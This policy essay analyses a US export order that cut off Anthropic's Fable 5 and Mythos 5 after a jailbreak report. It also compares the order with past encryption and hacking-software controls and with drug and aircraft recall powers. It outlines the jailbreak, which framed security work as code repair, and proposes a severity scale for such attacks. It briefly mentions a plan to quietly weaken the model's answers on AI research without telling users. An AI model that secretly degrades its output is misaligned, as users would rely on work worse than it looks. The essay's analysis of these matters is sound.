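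The legal grounds don't match the complaint officials made to Anthropic, which was about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. This may explain the mismatch, since that suspicion would fit the military-intelligence provision much better. But Anthropic says officials never mentioned this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak, and a new classifier on Fable 5 wouldn't stop someone who already had access to Mythos.

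### Is using a hosted model an export?

Sending a controlled item out of the United States is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a "deemed export". For example, if an American company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to India. Fable 5's users included foreigners in the United States, so the order's reach depended heavily on what counts as a "release".

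Export-control law fits a model's weights quite well, because handing them to a foreign national plausibly releases the technology itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would apply only to Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

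Using the model remotely is different, because the user sends text and gets text back. A Canadian nurse at an American hospital who asks Fable 5 about a drug dose learns the dose but nothing about how to build or run the model. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

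Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer turns into object code that people mostly can't read. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat session one. The analogy isn't perfect, since Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do distil its models. But distillation requires bulk access, so the risk would justify limiting that access and hardly justifies forbidding the nurse's question.

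Another theory is that the regulations cover what the model writes. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that helps someone build controlled software for cyberattacks, and the user certainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models without naming any kind of answer or any controlled item that an answer might help build. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers. The legal argument therefore depends on how much Amazon's report proved.

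The government had given up a better legal tool for restricting weights a year earlier. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the bureau doesn't enforce the entry for weights. Even in force, the entry would have done little to restrict remote users. The House evidently saw this gap, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export law to remote access.

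Legal opinion on the order ranged from cautious to hostile. Rozenshtein found the framework "facially plausible", at least compared with the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The doubts seem well founded as the order applied to ordinary users, and strongest for users inside the United States, where the government had to rely on the deemed-export rule.

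Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded the 2018 Act. It also invoked a clause of sanctions law that protects "informational materials" from control. Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* once access returned, so the court never ruled on these claims. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

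### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. The first was a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), in which he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic from needing a licence for "deemed exports". Commerce thus let people use the model while keeping its theory that using a hosted model can be an export.

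Neither side published an agreement, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic did publish its own commitments. It will give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards and help from company staff. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share the fixes so officials can test them. It will also show officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and provide computing power for the government's own tests and research.

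These promises address a weakness in how June's events unfolded. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release but learned of a problem from Amazon two days afterward, and they and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious it was. The promises don't bind the government, though, so it could still send Anthropic another letter even if the company hands over a model early and answers every question.

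Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first version has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
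| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain. Ease of weaponisation is harder to score, because the requests were simple but the researchers had to do several steps by hand. Discoverability would have increased within days, as journalists described a method that first appeared in a private paper. The public accounts contain too little detail about breadth to score it with confidence.

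The proposal doesn't include a formula for combining the scores. Adding them up would be a mistake, because a harmless trick could rank as a greater emergency than a dangerous one. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. A famous, easy trick that works everywhere but adds no new capability would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A little-known method that gives experts a major boost on several kinds of attack, but takes real effort, might score 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. It would make more sense to look at capability gain first and, only if it is large, use the other scores to decide how quickly to respond.

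The score may also depend on who assigns it. A developer that wants to keep selling its model has a reason to score low, and an official who distrusts the developer may score high. Even so, the scale would have helped in the argument of 12 June. Amodei and the officials disagreed about whether the jailbreak was "serious". With the scale, they could at least have checked within hours whether GPT-5.5 gave the same results.

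### Did the government act reasonably?

There is a good case for the government's order. The warning came from a company that knew Anthropic's technology well and had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic's success, and officials asked an intelligence agency to check the findings. Anthropic had been saying publicly for two months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Officials who had heard Amodei compare the danger to a nuclear bomb were baffled when he wouldn't take a model down over a known flaw. If they were right about the risk, spending a week on careful evaluation would have given attackers a week to exploit the flaw, and they could restore the model if they turned out to be wrong. Only Anthropic could have acted instead, and it had a commercial reason to keep the model online.

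Anthropic also could not have repaired the model that afternoon. The technique presented security work as ordinary code repair, so a crude block would have stopped much of the programming people do with Fable 5, and the company needed more than a week to build and test something better. A short withdrawal was the only quick and certain remedy. Amodei himself had argued days earlier that governments should be able to block a frontier model that poses unacceptable risks, as long as the decision is based on outside assessment and protected against favouritism.

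This argument supports a brief pause to check the facts, but gives much less support to an order that lasted 18 days. The government went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. But Anthropic made its claim about weaker models on the first evening, and that claim didn't take weeks to test.

The order was also poorly targeted. Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 too, so vetted defenders who were already using it with fewer safeguards lost access. Nationality also had little to do with the risk. Read literally, the order let an American criminal keep using the bypass but cut off the hospital's Canadian nurse. It removed the supposed danger only because Anthropic, unable to sort its users by nationality, shut the model down for everyone.

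Sorting users would also have been difficult for deployers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a company might have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that passes requests to a restricted model, in case any of those requests come from a foreign employee. This would be very hard for a hospital with an international staff to do overnight.

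The government has published little evidence for its decision. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests models. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The government may have had secret intelligence about China that would explain the urgency. If so, it could have briefed Anthropic's senior staff, who would have needed to know about it to fix the problem.

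Officials never published the standard that Fable 5 had failed or the one it had to meet to return. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Without a published standard, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the order was a precaution or retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks insisted that the order and the dispute were unrelated. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

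Other developers adjusted anyway. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration. A person familiar with the June events described their result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't cooperate with the voluntary testing that Trump had set up by executive order.

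Anthropic's practical way to contest the order was to persuade the people who had issued it. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which people familiar with the talks said reduced friction. A hospital that Anthropic turns down for its cyber program is in much the same position, because it has to persuade Anthropic. But Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars and could send a delegation to Washington. Its customers abroad had lost access to the same models and took no part in those meetings.

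## What did export controls on encryption and hacking software achieve?

Decades before the June 2026 order, the United States used export law to limit what software could do. In the 1990s, American companies usually had to weaken their encryption before selling it abroad. Because encryption makes information unreadable without the right key, the agencies that intercept foreign communications wanted as little of it in use as possible. From 2013, governments also tried to control tools for breaking into computers. Both sets of controls restricted products that honest customers needed as much as dangerous ones did.

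### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, when hardly anyone outside governments used strong encryption, the United States put it on the Munitions List of military goods that need State Department approval before export. It stayed there long after banks and computer companies began to need it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the government tried and failed to gain legal control over encryption research, then found that it could control what companies sold.

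The Commerce Department ran a separate and milder list for goods with both civilian and military uses. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had asked for, compares the two:

| | Munitions List (State) | Dual-use list (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before export | Required | Generally not required |
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
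| Must officials consider whether foreign suppliers sell the same thing? | No | Yes |
| Can a judge review the decision? | No | Yes |

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed that mass-market programs could move from the stricter list to the Commerce list if their encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. The RSA keys used to exchange those keys could have at most 512 bits. Programs weakened to meet these limits became known as "export-grade". The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

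Officials also made exceptions for particular customers. Banks could use encryption of any strength for moving money, and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get a licence for encryption stronger than 40 bits. AI developers' verified-access schemes work similarly, and the encryption rules show how such a scheme can fail to cover someone who needs it. Intruders broke into a multinational company's support office in China and apparently copied its files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the office didn't easily qualify for stronger encryption.

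### How weak was a 40-bit key?

A bit is either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A full-strength 128-bit key is only about three times as long but has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is 2⁸⁸ times as many.

In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so testing every 40-bit key would have taken 15 days. At that speed, testing every 128-bit key would take about 13 trillion trillion years.

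The previous summer, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA had broken a message from Netscape's online shop that was encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Doligez noted that many people had access to that much computing power. By 1996, a student could do anything with a 40-bit key that the NSA could do in 1992.

The 512-bit limit on RSA keys is less generous than it sounds. An RSA key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and an attacker can find those primes much more quickly than they could try every possible key.

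### Why Americans got the weak version too

American law never limited the strength of encryption inside the United States. But technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and few wanted to market and support two versions of a product. Netscape did offer two versions of its browser, one with export-grade encryption that anyone could download and a boxed American one that supported 128-bit keys. According to the National Research Council, far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace, though many wouldn't.

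Some suppliers removed more than the rules required. The rules treated cryptography leniently when it was used to check users' identities, which was the purpose of a program called Kerberos. But Kerberos could also encrypt messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code to be safe. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to value export controls at least as much for their effect on the American market as for their effect abroad.

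Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 was a more extreme case, because a rule about foreigners left Americans without the whole product. But an AI developer has less reason than Netscape to give everyone the weaker version, because it can apply different safeguards to different customers of the same hosted model if it has already checked who they are.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a chip for encrypting telephone calls that would be stronger than many commercial products but still let police listen with legal authority. Each device would have two unique keys, held in escrow for authorised agencies. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that each encrypted communication began with a copy of its own key, encrypted with another key that the government knew. Government wiretappers could unlock that copy and use it to decrypt the rest, however strong the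 main encryption was.

The Clipper chip used 80-bit keys, whereas the existing national standard used 56-bit keys, so an ordinary eavesdropper would have had about 17 million times as many possible keys to search. Clipper therefore gave users better protection but let the state override it.

In 1994 Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. The chip checked the government's copy of the key with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could find a fake copy that passed the check after trying about 65,000 values. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, who thinks the media distorted this story. Baker says that the bypass took considerable effort and that Blaze hadn't questioned the security the chip gave its users. That is a fair defence of the encryption, but the government wanted the chip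 so that it could listen in, and the people it most wanted to monitor had the most reason to make the effort to bypass it.

The government adopted the standard, but few customers wanted it. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a legal history of the government's key escrow plans, calls the chip initiative "late, unlamented". In 1995 the administration tried again with software, offering easier exports for 64-bit products if someone held the keys in escrow. Historians haven't settled why the policy failed. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four possible causes: growing public knowledge of cryptography, constitutional challenges, disagreement over legislation, and companies' fear of losing foreign sales. It finds that earlier scholars did little to establish how much each mattered.

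A government doesn't need a built-in override like the Clipper chip to restrict a hosted AI model, because it can order the developer to change or withdraw the service. An override would matter more for copies that customers run themselves, such as the version of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Clipper is a discouraging precedent for those copies. Customers may avoid a product that someone else can override, and those who accept it may find a way to disable the override.

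### From key lengths to customers

President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) set the terms in November 1996 for moving export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed this encryption from the Munitions List on 30 December. Exporters had long wanted the move, but Clinton withheld one of the main advantages of the Commerce list by letting officials refuse a licence even when foreign companies sold comparable products. He also declared the facts about foreign products too sensitive for courts to review.

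The department also used its new authority to influence what companies built. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a company could export 56-bit encryption for two years if it promised to develop or sell "key recovery" products. These products would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user knowing, and whoever held the keys had to hand them over within two hours of a lawful request. The company had to show progress every six months to renew its permission.

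This bargain didn't last the full two years. In September 1998 the administration relaxed the rules for 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption. Diffie and Landau describe several sources of pressure. Online commerce needed encryption, and programmers around the world were sharing open-source software that no single company controlled. European governments grew suspicious after details emerged about Echelon, an American-led interception network. The US military wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, which companies had little reason to build if they couldn't export it. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five congressional committees, and the administration gave way before the House could vote.

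The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers in almost every country, usually after a single technical review. People who published open-source encryption code only had to notify the bureau. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product counted as "retail". The bureau also kept its restrictions on seven states that the US accused of supporting terrorism.

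The main test had therefore changed from how strong the product was to who was buying it. That made sense because encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. Restrictions on AI models that find software flaws face the same difficulty.

### Is code speech?

The encryption rules treated the same program differently in print and on disk. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but that the same programs on a diskette needed a licence as a "defense article". The 1996 rule kept this distinction. Clinton justified it by saying that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not because of any information it might convey.

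Philip Zimmermann's program Pretty Good Privacy showed how awkward the distinction was. It encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge the book.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, brought the best-known lawsuit because he wanted to publish the code of a new encryption method online without applying for a licence. He won in a federal district court in 1996 and before a panel of the Ninth Circuit in 1999. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. It found that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech before publication, because they gave officials very broad discretion without firm deadlines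 or adequate court review. The panel did not hold that all software is expressive.

The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened. Diffie and Landau report that the government used the new regulations of 2000 to have the case declared moot. Bernstein had won twice and helped pressure the government, but his case produced no binding appeals ruling.

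Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. A district court ruled against him in 1998 because it considered source code mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should also consider what the code does and the government's interest in national security. It did not decide whether the old export regulations had been constitutional, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new ones.

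A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could cite *Junger*, but nobody can read billions of weights and learn a method from them, as programmers can with source code. Özden's argument about Claude avoids this problem because it relies on the values that a company trains into a model. Even so, Clinton's point about function applies more strongly to weights than to Bernstein's code. An order that limits a hosted model also leaves the developer free to publish its research, so it restrains speech less directly than a rule against posting code.

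### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Browsers and web servers begin a secure connection by agreeing on a type of encryption. Software from the 1990s included export-grade options to comply with export controls, and many servers still accepted those options 15 years after the controls changed.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited these old options. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a server changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which a browser with the bug accepts even though it didn't request one. The attacker then factors the key and can read or change the traffic. Servers usually kept the same export-grade key until they restarted, so breaking one key could expose many connections. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s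 security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the key for the NSA's website. This let them insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's network.

The Logjam attack, announced that May, used export-grade Diffie–Hellman, another method for two computers to agree on a key. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself. The server's signature on its reply didn't cover the type of encryption it had chosen, so an attacker could pass off a weak choice as a strong one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 92 percent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two 512-bit primes, the large numbers the method depends on. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about 70 seconds.

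Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers exposed to FREAK, and Adrian and colleagues did the same for Logjam. In the table, "secure servers" are those that use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic.

| Share of servers exposed | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, last published scan | Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
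| Secure servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All secure servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | Not reported |

These figures measure exposure, not break-ins. An attacker still needed a position on the network and, for FREAK, a victim with a vulnerable browser. The export rules were also only partly to blame, because software makers and server operators could have removed the old options at any time after 2000. But without the rules, no one would have had a reason to build those options in. Adrian and colleagues point out that the government meant only the NSA to be able to break these keys, and that 20 years of better algorithms and computers let others break them too.

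A restriction on a hosted model is easier to undo than export-grade encryption, because the developer can change it centrally, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its biology classifier. Export-grade keys also made their users less safe, whereas a model's refusal usually leaves users as secure as they were. The closer parallel is Anthropic's original plan to weaken Fable 5's answers on AI research without telling users, who might then have relied on work that was worse than it looked.

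### The controls on hacking software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on a common list of sensitive exports, which each country applies through its own laws. In December 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the list. Reports that authoritarian governments were using European-made spyware against dissidents had prompted calls for controls.

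The controls defined intrusion software as software that evaded monitoring tools or defeated a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating such software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't cover the software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop wouldn't need a licence.

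This wording described spyware well, but it also covered much of defensive security. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program misbehave. Many exploits fit the definition of intrusion software, so detailed instructions for writing one could count as controlled technology. Companies that test their customers' defences also use tools that deliver exploits.

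The Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply the controls in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to all destinations but Canada, with few exceptions. The draft alarmed security researchers. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to send that company the full technical details, and a security team with foreign staff could have needed one for its internal discussions. The department received hundreds of comments, many hostile, and did not put the draft into effect.

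The United States went back to its Wassenaar partners to renegotiate the text. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, advised the American side. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and narrowed the wording on software.

The Commerce Department issued a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule included a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send most of these tools to most customers without applying for a licence. The exception excludes embargoed countries and most government customers in countries such as China and Russia. It also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to attack a system without its owner's permission. The rule is more permissive for disclosing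 vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

Almost eight years passed between the first international text and an American rule that defenders could accept. The controls also had limited reach over the spyware trade. Israel, home to the spyware maker NSO Group, isn't a member of Wassenaar, though it has its own export controls. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, which restricted one company without requiring officials to define its whole class of product.

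Like the 2013 definition, Anthropic's rules for cybersecurity requests do not reliably distinguish defence from attack. The 2021 rule addresses this by basing restrictions on who the recipient is and what the exporter knows, and the companies' verification programs use similar criteria. A developer can change its rules much faster than 40 governments can. The June 2026 order had no exception for defenders at first, and vetted organisations waited two weeks for one.

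### Did the controls buy time?

The National Research Council identified two aims of export controls on encryption. Officials wanted to delay its spread, which they never expected to stop permanently, and to give the government a way to monitor and influence commercial products. The Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign suppliers offered ordinary software with encryption built in.

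Critics cited a survey that found 1,181 encryption products around the world by March 1996. But most people don't look for a separate encryption program, and the council found serious weaknesses in the literature for several foreign products, including a British program that accepted a one-character key. The council didn't think American security programs were better on average, but it expected companies to prefer products from established suppliers.

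The council also saw limits to the government's case. Major powers made their own encryption, which American export rules couldn't affect. Few people in the United States used encryption either, so the controls can't fully explain why it was rare abroad. Still, Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, conclude that it succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. It broke down in the 1990s, when computers and the internet gave ordinary businesses a reason to want encryption.

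Even the 40-bit limit was a real concession by the NSA, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select messages for recording and can't easily sort messages it has to decrypt first. Diffie and Landau estimate that weak encryption on even a few percent of the world's communications would have been a formidable barrier to this kind of spying.

The licensing process also served the second aim. Companies had to show the government in detail how their products worked, and they designed new ones to get approval. Anthropic's promise of early access for government evaluators after June 2026 gives officials similar knowledge of a model, without formally requiring a licence for each release.

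Delaying the spread of AI models that can find software flaws may be more useful than delaying the spread of encryption was. The delay in encryption mainly let the NSA keep listening for longer, whereas defenders can use a delay in these models to repair flaws before attackers find them. But this works only if defenders keep their access while others wait, and the June order at first prevented them from keeping it. The delay also achieves little if foreign developers already offer the same capability.

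The biggest difference between encryption software and a hosted AI model is that users can copy the software. As the National Research Council observed, anyone can copy software perfectly at almost no cost, so a single program taken abroad can supply an unlimited number of users. The same is true of a model's weights once they leave the developer's control, but a developer can cut off access to a hosted model centrally. An export order against a hosted model can therefore work much better than the encryption rules did.

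A mistaken restriction can also do more damage when the model is hosted. A foreign hospital that had bought an encryption program in 1995 could keep using it whatever the US government decided next, but Fable 5's users lost the model in an evening. Restrictions on hosted models therefore need a deadline, a judge and a duty to check what foreign suppliers already sell even more than encryption controls did, and the Munitions List offered exporters none of these.

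## Should governments license models or hold a power of recall?

The United States has used export laws against software, but those laws restrict where a product may go. Drug and aircraft laws address whether a product is safe enough to use, and they give an agency two powers. *Licensing* forbids a product until the agency approves it. A *recall power* lets the agency order the restriction, repair or withdrawal of a product that people already use. For AI models, governments have also tried voluntary testing, in which a developer lets officials examine a model but still decides whether to release it.

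### Drugs and aircraft

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The company pays for the trials and the agency's scientists check the results. Amodei estimates in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this process typically takes seven to eight years.

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA has to start proceedings to remove it, and a maker that resists can delay the outcome for years. In 2019 a large trial found no benefit from Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The FDA proposed to withdraw its approval in 2020, but the maker fought the proposal and the drug stayed approved until April 2023. The health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it poses an imminent hazard, as happened in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin. Often the maker withdraws a drug before the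 FDA acts, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for building copies of it. If aircraft in service turn out to have a dangerous fault that others of the same design probably share, the agency issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the affected aircraft, repair them, fly them differently or stop flying them. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with an emergency directive, and on 24 January it approved an inspection that let them return to service.

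| | What the agency needs to see | Usual speed | Emergency speed | How to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval (FDA) | Trials showing that the drug is safe and works | Years of trials, then a review of about six to ten months | Faster review for urgent drugs | Hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Drug withdrawal (FDA) | Evidence that the drug is unsafe or doesn't work | Months or years | Immediate, by order of the health secretary | Hearing, then a federal appeals court |
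| Aircraft type certificate (FAA) | Proof that the design meets published standards | Usually years | None | Federal appeals court |
| Airworthiness directive (FAA) | An unsafe condition likely to affect other aircraft of the design | Months, with public comment | About a day | Propose another fix, or go to a federal appeals court |

The airworthiness directive suits hosted AI models quite well. Users of a hosted model all depend on the same weights, much as aircraft of one type share a design, so a single flaw can affect all of them and a single order can address it. The FAA can also order measures milder than grounding. A directive for a model could likewise require the developer to restrict one capability and leave the rest alone.

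Prior approval is harder to transfer from drugs to AI models. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug as directed, but the worst harm from a model may come from people trying to misuse it, and testers can't recruit a representative sample of future attackers. Developers also keep changing their models and safeguards after release. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier after about two months, and a law requiring approval for each change would have made biologists wait longer for that change. An agency could exempt changes that improve a safeguard, but it might disagree with the company about whether a classifier that blocks fewer requests is an improvement.

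### The licensing proposal of 2023

The best-known case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that the most capable models can develop dangerous abilities without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that these abilities spread quickly to other people.

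Anderljung and colleagues wanted experts to set safety standards, and developers to register and report to regulators so that officials would know what was being developed. They considered voluntary compliance and penalties for companies that broke the standards. But a penalty comes too late if the violation causes a catastrophe, so they suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one. They also wanted developers to keep assessing models after release, and warned that badly designed rules could slow useful innovation or entrench large companies.

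At the time, much of this concerned abilities that models didn't yet have. Amodei says Anthropic thought laws written then would probably impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so it supported only transparency rules. State laws now require some of the reporting that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. The United States still has no general licensing law for models.

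### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order requires agencies to build a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

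Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development meets that threshold. It can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does.

The order's section on testing ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The disclaimer did not prevent this because it limits only what that section authorises, not the government's other legal powers.

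This arrangement is quick, and it gives officials knowledge they would otherwise lack. But the order doesn't specify what should happen if a model does badly. The threshold is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump changed his mind, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

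### What the European Commission can order

The EU has a recall power. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 93*), the Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model (the Act's word for its developer) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent would be €600 million.

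Under the article, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only meet the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". It seems odd for the most severe measures to have the vaguest test, though a court might well expect the Commission to have strong evidence before using them.

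Providers have the procedural rights set out in the EU's law on product safety checks, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. A company normally learns the exact grounds for a measure and has at least ten working days to respond before it takes effect, unless the matter is urgent. It can then challenge the measure in the EU's courts. The Commission may also start with a "structured dialogue", and can make a provider's promises binding instead of issuing an order.

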